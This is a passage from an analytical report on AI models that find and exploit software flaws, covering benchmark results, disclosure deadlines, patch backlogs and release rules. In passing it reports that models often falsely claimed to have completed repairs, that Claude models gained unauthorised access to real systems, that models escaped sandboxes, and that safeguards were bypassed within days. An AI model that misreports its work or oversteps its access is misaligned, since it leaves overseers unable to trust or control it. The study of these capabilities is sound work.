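The second objection has held up better. Reproducing a flaw shows that the program misbehaves, but not that an attacker could gain anything. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that Mythos Preview found remotely triggerable flaws in the Linux kernel but failed to exploit any of them, although it did build working attacks for users who already had an account on the machine. Mozilla generally rates flaws by the type of crash and assumes, without building exploits to check, that a determined attacker could exploit any of the serious ones. Stenberg thinks even curl's high-severity flaw would probably just crash the program in a real attack. A 94.2% true-positive rate therefore doesn't measure how many of the flaws an attacker could use.

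Ottenheimer's complaints on flyingpenguin about missing figures and unconfirmed findings were fair in April. Mozilla has since confirmed 271 findings and released details of a sample, and the dashboard gives most of the missing figures. Outsiders still have no way to judge the findings that nobody has checked.

### What a credible severity claim should include

A developer that announces thousands of serious flaws usually can't describe them publicly, because attackers could use the descriptions. It can still publish enough information for outsiders to judge the total.

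| What to publish | What readers could judge from it | What Anthropic had published by November |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling method | Whether the checked findings resemble the rest | High and critical findings get priority, with no account of how it chooses among them |
| Reviewers | Whether they are independent and know the software | Six outside firms that Anthropic engaged, plus maintainers' ratings where they exist |
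| Error rates | How often the model reports flaws that aren't real | Firms did not confirm 5.8% of reviewed findings, with duplicates and "won't fix" flaws counted as real |
| Severity breakdown | How many ratings survive review | Ratings by Claude and the firms, but only for flaws it has reported or plans to report |

For each finding on its ledger, Anthropic also publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the full details, including any severity ratings that Claude and the outside firm had given by then. Once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recalculate the hash to check whether they have changed. This is a useful safeguard against Anthropic altering its claims later, but it can't show that the claims were right.

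The biggest gap is the lack of a random sample. If Anthropic picked 400 of its unreviewed high and critical findings at random and had the firms check them, it could estimate the share that deserve their rating to within about five percentage points. This would take little work compared with what the firms have already done, since they have reviewed almost sixteen times that number.

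## Whether AI can turn flaws into working attacks

A confirmed, correctly rated flaw may be of no use to an attacker until someone builds an exploit for it. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly because the model could build exploits. Since the launch, several groups have measured how often it succeeds and how close other models come.

### From a crash to full control

Some flaws, such as the missing login check in Carrel, hardly need an exploit. Most of the flaws in the tests below are memory errors, which are much harder to use. A memory error often only crashes the program. An attacker may have no way to reach the faulty code from outside, or may be able to corrupt only memory that doesn't matter. Operating systems and browsers also defend against such errors, for instance by putting code and data in unpredictable places or confining a program to a sandbox. An exploit that gets past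 these obstacles may still work only occasionally, which is a problem for an attacker who gets one attempt.

Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, measured how far up this ladder a model can climb. They chose 41 patched flaws in V8, the software that runs the code in web pages for Chrome, Edge and many other programs. The ladder has five rungs:

1. The model's input reaches the faulty code.
2. The input triggers the flaw, for instance by crashing the program.
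3. The model gains partial control of memory inside V8's sandbox.
4. It gains some access to memory outside the sandbox.
5. It takes control of V8 and can run code of its own choosing.

Each model got the flawed version of V8, the patch that fixed it and up to 300 turns, with V8's normal defences switched on. Each model had three runs at each flaw. Software checked every result. For the three highest rungs, it used secret values that changed each time, so a model could not pass by falsely claiming success. The table covers four of the nine models and shows the number of flaws on which each model reached each rung.

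| Rung | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
| Partial control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| Some access outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Public models could trigger many of the flaws but almost never escaped the sandbox. GPT-5.5 did use one flaw to run its own code when Lee and Brumley put it inside OpenAI's coding tool. That run cost about $18, while Mythos Preview's runs on the same flaw typically cost $43.

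Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any of the 41. Mythos Preview's runs cost $204 on average, so all 123 runs cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each flaw it exploited. Some of its exploits were also very good. For one flaw, the public exploits worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview's worked almost every time. Lee and another expert had once discussed the same plan and dismissed it as too complex, according to Cheng and colleagues. Brumley, writing for Bugcrowd, a company that connects businesses with security researchers, compared the model to a well-trained exploitation specialist, though not to the very best.

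Even an attack at the highest level doesn't give control of the whole computer. In a browser, it takes over one tab, and the attacker would normally need at least one more flaw to take over the rest of the machine.

### An independent run of the same test

For these results, Anthropic ran the Claude models itself and gave the transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, later ran its own version of the test, with the developers' external safeguards switched off for the American models. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Mythos Preview scored 57.2, GPT-5.5 40.7, Claude Opus 4.8 38.1 and the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 21.4.

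Lee and Brumley divide the five rungs into 16 abilities, and a model's score is the percentage of these it demonstrated across all the flaws. Nine of the 16 belong to the first three rungs, so a model could score 56 without leaving the sandbox. GPT-5.5's 40.7 therefore doesn't mean it exploited two-fifths of the flaws. The 16.5-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview also looks small next to the difference in complete exploits in Lee and Brumley's main test, which was 18 to none.

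### ExploitGym, with defences off and on

ExploitBench covers only one piece of software. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model got an input that triggers it and two hours to turn that input into an exploit. To succeed, the model had to run code without permission and use it to retrieve a secret. An AI judge then checked that the exploit used the intended flaw.

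Wang and colleagues first switched off standard defences. They then switched the defences on and retried the flaws that each model had exploited.

| Result | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited the intended flaw, defences off | 157 | 120 | 54 | 15 |
| Exploited it again, defences on | 45 | 21 | 3 | 0 |
| Retrieved the secret through any flaw, defences off | 226 | 210 | 65 | 36 |

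Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17% of the total, but no model could have reached 100%. The benchmark's makers told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% of the flaws can be exploited this way, which would mean Mythos Preview succeeded on a little over a quarter of those. The time limit also held it back. With six hours per flaw, its total was still rising at the end, whereas Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half-hour.

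Standard defences stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and more than 80% of GPT-5.5's. Owners of well-configured systems are therefore better protected, but 45 exploits that survive these defences are still a lot for one model to produce at two hours each.

The two leading models look much closer in the last row of the table. Both often exploited a different flaw from the one they had been given, GPT-5.5 in 90 cases and Mythos Preview in 69. A real attacker would not care which flaw worked, but much of the software was old, and the models' training data may have included other flaws in it. GPT-5.5 also did better on the Linux kernel, exploiting 22 flaws to Mythos Preview's 12.

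Anthropic also took part in this test. Two of its researchers are co-authors, alongside staff from OpenAI and Google, although the academic authors designed the benchmark. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 trials. Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview got an extra file of instructions, while Cheng and colleagues write that every model had identical prompts. A Claude model was the only judge for these trials, and in a check of 58 cases it twice accepted an exploit that used the wrong flaw. These details might have added a few successes to Mythos Preview's total, but they can hardly explain a rise from 15 to 157.

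### Simulated intrusions

Breaking into an organisation takes more than one exploit, because an intruder has to get in, look around, steal passwords and move from machine to machine. The AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can do this on simulated networks. It found that Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert-level exercises and completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 completed the same attack in two of ten, and no model before Mythos had completed it, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

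Three successes in ten attempts is practically the same result as two in ten. Epoch AI suggests that the models looked so similar in some comparisons because some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Project Glasswing's members received a stronger version in April. When the Institute tested that version, the model completed a second simulation, an industrial control system named Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. Every other model had failed all ten. Mythos Preview's earlier failure against a simulated industrial network, which Ottenheimer had pointed to in April, is therefore no longer reassuring.

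The 32-step network had no active defenders to watch for odd behaviour, cut off infected machines or change passwords. The result shows that the model can plan and carry out a long attack, but it shows little about how well the model would do against a bank with a security team on duty.

### Whether cheaper models can do the same

Many sceptics based their case on a comparison by the security company AISLE, which gave eight smaller or cheaper models the relevant stretch of code for two flaws that Mythos Preview had found, along with hints about what to look for. All eight recognised the flaw in FreeBSD, but only one fully identified the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. AISLE later built a system that narrowed down the code automatically, and a very small model using it found the FreeBSD flaw again. AISLE did not report finding the OpenBSD flaw this way.

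Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested models under conditions closer to Mythos Preview's. It gave models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 a set of tools and the file that contained the flaw, and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None found either of the two flaws tested. Most attempts failed even when Semgrep pointed to the exact function. Both tasks were still easier than Mythos Preview's, since Anthropic had given that model a whole program to search.

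The two experiments are compatible. A well-designed system can make up for a weaker model by doing much of the searching, as Niels Provos also found, but somebody has to build that system. AISLE sells one, so it has an interest in concluding that the model matters less than the system around it. Neither experiment tested whether the cheaper models could build a working exploit, and AISLE asked its models only to reason about how one might work. Anthropic reported at launch that Mythos Preview had written an exploit for the FreeBSD flaw that gave a stranger complete control of the machine.

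Cheaper models soon got better at finding flaws. In June, Semgrep and another company, Graphistry, found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at discovering vulnerabilities and investigating attacks, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). But in July, GLM-5.2 scored little more than a third as high as Mythos Preview when CAISI ran ExploitBench.

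Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks also put Mythos Preview ahead of the trend, by about seven months (range 3 to 13), and GPT-5.5 by about three months (range 1 to 5). Most of those benchmarks measure exploit building. Epoch AI was unsure how large the advance in discovery was, because no public benchmark was hard enough to show it. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations rose to more than three times their 2025 level in May, but Anthropic's partners had just received free credits to look for them, and earlier models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview was probably better at discovery because it raised fewer false alarms and was a better judge of which flaws mattered.

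### The newest models

By September, other models had exceeded Mythos Preview's scores from spring. GLM-5.3's results and Mythos 5's ExploitBench score come from Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* (2026), and the other figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | ExploitBench score | ExploitGym success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5 | 30.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not given | 30.4% |
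| Claude Mythos 5 | 78.0 | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70 | 22.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4 | 15.0% |

Companies ran these tests with different time limits and settings, so only large differences in their scores are informative. GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can now download, came close to the score CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by two weeks because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In November, Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.2 was even better at discovering vulnerabilities, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*.

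GPT-6 Astra's perfect score means that ExploitBench, four months after its release, can no longer distinguish between the best models. The score may also overstate the model's ability, because all 41 flaws are public and some have published exploits, which could have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore made a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that came to light between June and August. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra exploited them in 39% of attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5.5%, or 11.5% with looser limits.

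GPT-6 Astra's score may have dropped from 100% to 39% for reasons other than having memorised the older flaws. OpenAI warns that some of the 20 new flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules, and the new test also requires attacks on official releases of Chrome. Still, 39% on fresh flaws is better evidence of skill than 100% on old ones. During the test, the model also found and used two zero-days that nobody had told it about.

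### Flaws that nobody has published

Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, did more to guard against memorised answers. Their October study used five non-public software environments. Four contained flaws the researchers had investigated, including some they had reported privately that were still unpatched. The fifth was a protocol variant they built themselves.

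Testing models on nonpublic flaws matters because a published flaw usually comes with a description and a patch, and sometimes an exploit. A model that has seen these in training, or can look them up during the test, may succeed without working out the answer itself. It would then seem better at exploiting and repairing zero-days than it is. Using nonpublic flaws greatly reduces this problem, though Heldt and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the material was absent from the training data.

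They asked seven combinations of model and software tools either to exploit a flaw or to repair it, and scored each attempt from 0 to 1. The average scores were:

| Environment | Attack | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| D0 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| D1 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Models did better at repair than at attack in two environments and worse in three. The averages don't show that attacking is easier in general, because Heldt and colleagues chose software they knew well rather than a random sample, and a repair had to both stop the attack and keep the program working. In these environments, Claude Opus 5 was much better at attack than repair, while GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly better at repair. GLM-5.3 did about as well at attack as Opus 5.

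The researchers also checked whether repairs held against other exploits. In 524 periods between changes to the software, a test showed that the defender had stopped the original exploit. In 92 of those periods, or 18%, another exploit still worked. Some of the periods fell in the middle of a repair, so 18% is not the failure rate of finished patches. Still, blocking the attack in the bug report may leave the underlying flaw open, and a maintainer who tests an AI-written patch only against that attack may wrongly conclude that the flaw is fixed.

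In a longer contest, where the attacker could read each repair and try again, the attacker won 115 of 117 rounds. This result is less alarming than it looks, because the attacker also won whenever a repair broke the program, many rounds belonged to the same continuing contest, and Heldt and colleagues closely reviewed the state of the patch in only five rounds. The models' own reports were also unreliable. On the nonpublic tasks, nine of twelve claims to have completed a repair were false.

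### Which results bear on a release

Of the tests available in May, ExploitBench was the most relevant to a release decision, because it compared Mythos Preview with public models on a version of V8 that had the same defences as the one in people's browsers. In the main test, Mythos Preview exploited 18 flaws and the public models exploited none. This supports Anthropic's caution in April better than the 157 successes on ExploitGym do, because most of those exploits failed once Wang and colleagues switched the defences on. With defences off, ExploitGym mainly measures skill under laboratory conditions, but it is still a fair way to compare models, and its results are a warning to anyone whose equipment lacks modern protection.

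The comparison with public models has to be repeated for every release. A result that justified holding back a model in April was a much weaker reason to do so by August, when people would soon be able to download one with a similar score.

These capability tests also ran without the safeguards that public users face, so the results apply to vetted customers and people who have found a way around the classifiers. When Wang and colleagues restored OpenAI's default filters, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards any exploit, though the researchers did not try to disguise their requests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused on ten exploit-building tasks. Ordinary users could therefore find GLM-5.2 more useful for an attack, even though it is the weaker model.

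OpenAI used such evidence to decide how to release GPT-6 Astra. In August, it concluded from internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Experts later found that, without safeguards, the model could use previously unknown flaws to run code in hardened browsers. OpenAI judged that the model had met the "Critical" threshold and released a public version that refuses to write exploits. The tests established how strong the safeguards needed to be, and the safety of the release then depended on whether they worked.

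The simulated intrusions are weaker evidence, because real networks often have people defending them. However, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems after a testing partner mistakenly connected the models to the internet.

These tests measured what models do by themselves, not how much they help an amateur, which was one of the main fears about a public release. A model that builds exploits unaided reduces the skill its user needs, but the user still has to choose targets, reach them and avoid getting caught. A trial that gave beginners the same simulated network, half of them with the model and half with only public tools, would test that fear much more directly than another ExploitBench score.

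## Disclosure deadlines and the queue of unpatched flaws

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the maintainers privately and waits until a deadline to publish it. Anthropic wrote in May that the deadline is conventionally 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if the maintainers finish one sooner. Those 45 days give users time to update before attackers can read the details.

The conventional disclosure deadline has changed before. In 2010 Google proposed 60 days for critical flaws, explaining that after a certain time users are better off knowing about a flaw because they can protect themselves, for instance by switching off the affected service (Google, 2010). Google lengthened the period to 90 days in February 2015.

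### Why a deadline can reduce attacks

In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu present an economic model in which a public body sets the disclosure deadline and the software's vendor then decides when to release a patch. The vendor bears only part of the harm that attacks do to its customers, so it typically patches later than would be best for everyone. A deadline gives the vendor a reason to patch sooner, but if it is too short, attackers get the details before there is a patch. The best deadline therefore usually lies between immediate publication and indefinite secrecy.

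A much simpler calculation, with invented numbers, shows the trade-off. Suppose the maintainers of Carrel, the program for clinics, need 40 days to fix a flaw if they hurry. With a 90-day deadline they take 80 days, and with no deadline they take 200. Every clinic installs the patch immediately. While the flaw is public and unpatched, attacks average 0.03 a day. While it is secret, only attackers who have found it independently can use it, so attacks average 0.0005 a day if rediscovery is rare and 0.01 if it is common.

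| Deadline | Days secret and unpatched | Days public and unpatched | Expected attacks, rediscovery rare | Expected attacks, rediscovery common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 0 | 40 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 30 days | 30 | 10 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| 90 days | 80 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| None | 200 | 0 | 0.10 | 2.00 |

A 90-day deadline is the best of the four deadlines when rediscovery is rare, but a 30-day deadline is better when rediscovery is common, even though it makes the flaw public ten days before the patch arrives.

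The case for a period of secrecy depends on three conditions:

- Attackers don't already know the flaw. If they do, secrecy mainly keeps users from protecting themselves.
- Maintainers usually finish the patch before anyone else finds the flaw.
- Attackers need time to turn a patch into an exploit. Otherwise, holding back the details after the patch comes out protects hardly anyone.

AI could help meet the second condition by writing patches faster, but it also makes rediscovery more likely. It makes the third harder to meet because a model can analyze a patch and identify the flaw it fixes.

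### How long the queue is

By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Another 827 confirmed flaws of the same severity were waiting for Anthropic to report them. The company said the number of patches was low because most reports were still well within the 90-day disclosure deadline, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who handle security reports were already overloaded.

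Anthropic also reported that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched, so it leaves out the slow cases.

Based on totals for flaws of every severity, the queue has grown since. The May figures are from Anthropic's dashboard, as quoted in a security mailing list message archived by Openwall (2026), and the November figures are from Anthropic.

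| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, and maintainers patched about three. The share of flaws patched doubled, but the number without a known patch tripled.

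The 90-day window no longer explains most of the backlog. By November, it had expired for all 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws in that group, 967 flaws (61%) would still have been unpatched.

Some of those 967 may not need a patch. Anthropic's totals can include flaws that others had already reported, and it had sent 1,129 of its May reports without outside review, so some were probably false alarms. Anthropic looks for unannounced fixes by scanning code with Claude, which can miss some. The true backlog is therefore smaller than the table suggests, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

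Maintainers do seem to have dealt with the worst flaws first. In May they had patched 14% of those rated high or critical but only about 2% of the rest. Severity ratings may be imprecise, but they were probably helping people decide what to fix. (Reports of serious flaws were also more likely to have had an outside review, which makes them easier to act on.)

Companies that scan their own code have patched flaws much faster than open-source projects. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these customers being able to fix their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. This suggests that a shortage of AI-written patches is not the main problem. Someone who knows the program still has to check that a patch works and breaks nothing else, then release it.

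The queue extends well beyond Anthropic's reports. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 had passed 100,000 by 13 November, more than double the total for 2025.

### What maintainers receive

Reports of real flaws arrive mixed with worthless ones. In March Google warned of a surge in AI-generated reports, some describing flaws that didn't exist and others flaws that hardly mattered (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs*). By early October, invalid reports had overwhelmed its reviewers. Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products through its reward programme (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Volunteer projects can afford far fewer reviewers than Google can. The pause also leaves people who find real and serious flaws with one less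 way to report them.

The AI companies have tried to reduce the burden. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a programme in which security engineers check the findings and help write patches and tests before maintainers have to deal with them. In the programme's first week, engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits worked with 19 open-source projects, found hundreds of bugs and submitted 64 proposed code changes, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). A proposed change saves a maintainer more time than a bug report alone does, but someone still has to review it.

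Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company includes a suggested patch where it can and tries to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports. If Anthropic and a maintainer disagree about severity, the company generally accepts the maintainer's rating.

Slower reporting keeps maintainers from being overwhelmed, but it leaves flaws waiting at Anthropic with no deadline, because the countdown starts only when the maintainer receives the report. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, and Anthropic had reported 1,862 of them to maintainers. Some of the other 4,147 may already have been fixed or reported by someone else, but the company acknowledges that many real flaws are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

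### Whether secrecy still helps

In April and May 2026, maintainers on the oss-security mailing list debated whether to keep handling AI-found flaws in private. Jeremy Stanley wrote on 28 April that he was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw discovered with a language model, and to stop working under embargo (the period when those who know about a flaw keep it secret). The next day Clemens Lang, who works on encryption software at Red Hat, wrote that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws while the first report was still secret.

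Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, drew on these observations to propose a rule that any flaw found with a public model should be treated as already public and fixed in the open. Under an embargo, maintainers have to do extra work to restrict who can see the report and the unfinished patch, which can delay the fix. If an attacker has found the flaw with the same model, the embargo leaves users waiting longer for a fix without protecting them. Another participant, Alan Coopersmith, said that Linux kernel developers and the makers of several programs that look up internet addresses seemed to agree.

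An account named ROI AI argued for keeping reports private because publishing them early puts maintainers under time pressure and helps attackers. It added that it had reported about a dozen flaws to one large project and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. Bachmeyer replied that many projects no longer answer invalid AI-generated reports, so hearing nothing proves little.

Lang's evidence is stronger than ROI AI's because he handles incoming reports, but it shows only that duplicates occur, not how often. It also comes from people who chose to report what they found, and attackers may search different programs or have worse tools. A maintainer who publishes every AI-found flaw immediately would give up secrecy even for flaws that nobody else has found. In the invented example, immediate publication was the worst choice when rediscovery was rare, and it was still worse than a 30-day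 deadline when rediscovery was common.

Others want to keep embargoes but make them shorter or run them better. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can build exploits from public clues about a flaw, so open-source projects need to patch and release faster. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, Fox (2026) of Red Hat defends a process based on human judgement and trust, however quickly AI finds flaws.

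### The deadlines get shorter

Two organisations that report many flaws announced shorter disclosure deadlines in November. On the 13th, Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, said it would gradually reduce its deadline from 90 days to 30. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) set out a single large cut.

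| | Reports made in late 2026 | From early 2027 | From January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, all flaws | 90 days | 60 days | 30 days |
| Anthropic, high or critical | 90 days | 30 days | No further change announced |
| Anthropic, all others | 90 days | 45 days | No further change announced |

Anthropic's reasons match two of the conditions for secrecy. It wrote that older policies assumed that people would write fixes at human speed and that others were unlikely to find the same flaw, but that "neither assumption holds today". It also reported more rediscovery as models improved, but gave no figures.

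Project Zero has also ended the extra 30 days it gave users to install a patch. If a vendor now releases a patch on day 90, Project Zero publishes the details the same day. Silvanovich (2026) argues in *Policy and Disclosure* that the extra time no longer makes much difference, because attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Anthropic still expects to wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full details, down from 45.

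Silvanovich thinks a flaw's severity should not affect its disclosure deadline, because severity changes how much harm an attack does but not how likely attackers are to find the flaw. Anthropic disagrees and gives maintainers more time for less serious flaws. Silvanovich's premise is right, but a maintainer who can't fix everything at once should usually fix the flaw that could do the most harm first, and longer deadlines for the others make that easier. Differences in severity matter less to Project Zero because it publishes only flaws of substantial severity.

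Vendors warned Project Zero that a very short deadline could push them to fix the reported flaws ahead of worse ones. They also feared that some companies would stop trying to meet a deadline they thought impossible. Silvanovich gives these concerns as reasons for shortening the deadline in steps.

Deadlines work best on a vendor that could patch faster but has other priorities, like the one in Arora's model. They do much less for maintainers who are already working as fast as they can. Suppose Carrel's two maintainers can fix one flaw a week and receive twenty reports at once. With a 90-day deadline, they fix twelve in time, and eight become public without a patch. A 30-day deadline raises the number of unpatched flaws made public to sixteen.

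Anthropic can avoid some of this by sending fewer reports at a time or granting extensions. A maintainer who is making progress can get 14 more days, and Anthropic will negotiate longer schedules for software that is hard to update. It also has not always enforced its deadline. In November it acknowledged that some serious flaws were more than 90 days old and still unpublished, and gave their maintainers another 30 days.

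Patching too quickly can also cause problems. Hendrix and Faler list November outages at Microsoft, Apple, the US aviation regulator and other organisations that may have resulted from rushed patches.

### PHP and OpenAI's five-stage plan

Secrecy was tested when the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that by some estimates runs most of the world's websites. Another firm, Wiz, independently found that flaw and a second one. OpenAI reported that PHP's maintainers led the work on fixes while OpenAI and its partners spent two months preparing protections.

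The PHP flaws stayed secret almost until the patches came out on 21 October. According to Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, the disclosure process broke down at release. Companies rushed to patch, and many websites had already gone offline as a precaution.

*PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (Syed and Khan, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business had also seen attempts to exploit the flaws before they became public. It was unclear whether any attempt succeeded on a real system, and there is no evidence that the attackers used AI. They may have found the flaws themselves or learned of them through a leak. Either way, the flaws did not stay entirely secret for two months, even with some of the industry's best-resourced companies involved.

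OpenAI then proposed a process for critical flaws that affect many products at once. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes its five stages:

1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw, assess it, and build and test a fix. They also use AI models to look for ways around the fix.
2. Organisations that need time to prepare get early notice. A hosting company might test a temporary protection, for example.
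3. Governments join the response.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, the group publishes guidance and helps people install it.

Maintainers have the final say over who hears about a flaw early. They weigh how many people an organisation can protect, how long it needs and whether it can keep a secret. The group reconsiders the schedule if the flaw leaks, attackers start using it, or work on the fix stalls.

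As with Project Glasswing, everyone left off the early list has to rely on whoever draws it up. But each added organisation increases the risk of a leak, and OpenAI has asked for advice on how to balance including more organisations against that risk. In the PHP response, a coalition of companies and several governments spent two months on two flaws. Maintainers can't repeat that effort for thousands of reports, so someone has to choose the few flaws that deserve it, which depends on judging severity correctly.

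### What secrecy means for a decision about release

A long queue of unpatched flaws strengthens the case for restricting a model. Bachmeyer's argument was about flaws that anyone could find with a public model. If only vetted defenders can run a more capable model, fewer people can rediscover the flaws it has found, and the embargoes on those flaws are more likely to hold. An unrestricted release would let attackers search the same code while thousands of reported flaws have no known patch. Restricting the model helps less as other developers' models catch up.

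But embargoes also keep outsiders from checking whether the flaws are bad enough to justify the restriction. Anthropic announced the restriction on 7 April and released Fable 5 on 9 June. A 90-day deadline on a flaw reported on 7 April ran until 6 July, so Anthropic made both decisions before outsiders could read the details of most of its evidence. Its 30-day deadline would shorten that wait, but only for flaws it has already reported.

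Some information can come out sooner. Google Project Zero names the vendor, the product and the report date soon after it reports a flaw, according to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. Anthropic doesn't name the affected project until the disclosure window closes. Naming projects earlier would show whether the flaws were in browsers or in abandoned programs, though OpenAI warns that even limited details can reveal a flaw. Independent reviewers who promise secrecy could study the full reports without that risk and publish a judgement of how serious the flaws are as a group.

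### Three rules for widening access

A developer that restricts a model needs a way to decide when to let more people use it. One option is a fixed date. It is easy to understand, the developer can't quietly move it, and defenders know how long they have. But patches may not arrive in time. If Anthropic had promised to lift every restriction after 180 days, Mythos Preview would have gone to the public on 4 October, with several thousand reported flaws probably still unpatched. A date chosen in April also couldn't account for what rival models would be able to do by October.

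Another option is to restrict the model until maintainers have patched a certain share of the known flaws. This links access to the repairs the restriction was meant to make possible, but Anthropic's figures show that it could delay release for years. To patch 80% of the flaws reported by 2 November, maintainers would have to fix about 3,440 more. At the average rate since May, that would take almost three years, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. The share might never reach 80%, because some reports may be false alarms and maintainers may decide not to fix some flaws.

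A patching target would also reward a developer for searching less. Each new report adds to the number of flaws to patch, so a company that wanted to release its model could stop scanning to avoid moving further from the target. A better target would count only serious flaws that reviewers had confirmed by a set date, and give more weight to those in widely used software. Even then, it would cover only flaws the developer knew about, and others could find more after a release.

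The remaining option is to wait for adequate safeguards. Anthropic set this condition in May and judged it met in June. The condition most directly addresses what the public could do with the model. If classifiers reliably block requests to find and exploit flaws, a public release adds little danger, even while many flaws remain unpatched.

This rule's weakness is that the developer decides what counts as adequate. Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its release. A credible version of the rule would need outside testers, a published passing standard, and a plan for withdrawing access if the safeguards failed.

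Safeguards are a better condition for a public release than the number of serious unpatched flaws or a fixed date, but the other two can still help. The number of flaws gives some idea of how much damage a safeguard failure could do, and so of how strong the safeguards need to be. A fixed date could serve as a deadline for the developer to review the restriction and publish its reasons for keeping or lifting it, without committing the developer to a release.

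## The time between a published patch and its installation

Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers have fixed it, but a fix protects only the people who install it. For everyone else it can increase the danger, because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw.

Anyone reading Carrel's public code could work out its flaw from the added login check. Microsoft keeps the source code of Windows private, but specialists can still find what changed by comparing the program before and after an update. That used to be slow, expert work, so users had time to update. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) notes that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's patch. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit.

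The patch gap often has two parts. The first is the wait between a public fix and a release that contains it, when ordinary users cannot yet install the fix. The second is the time users then take to install the release.

### Exploits within hours of a patch

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested how quickly AI models could turn patches into exploits. They published the study on 8 June, the day before Fable 5 came out.

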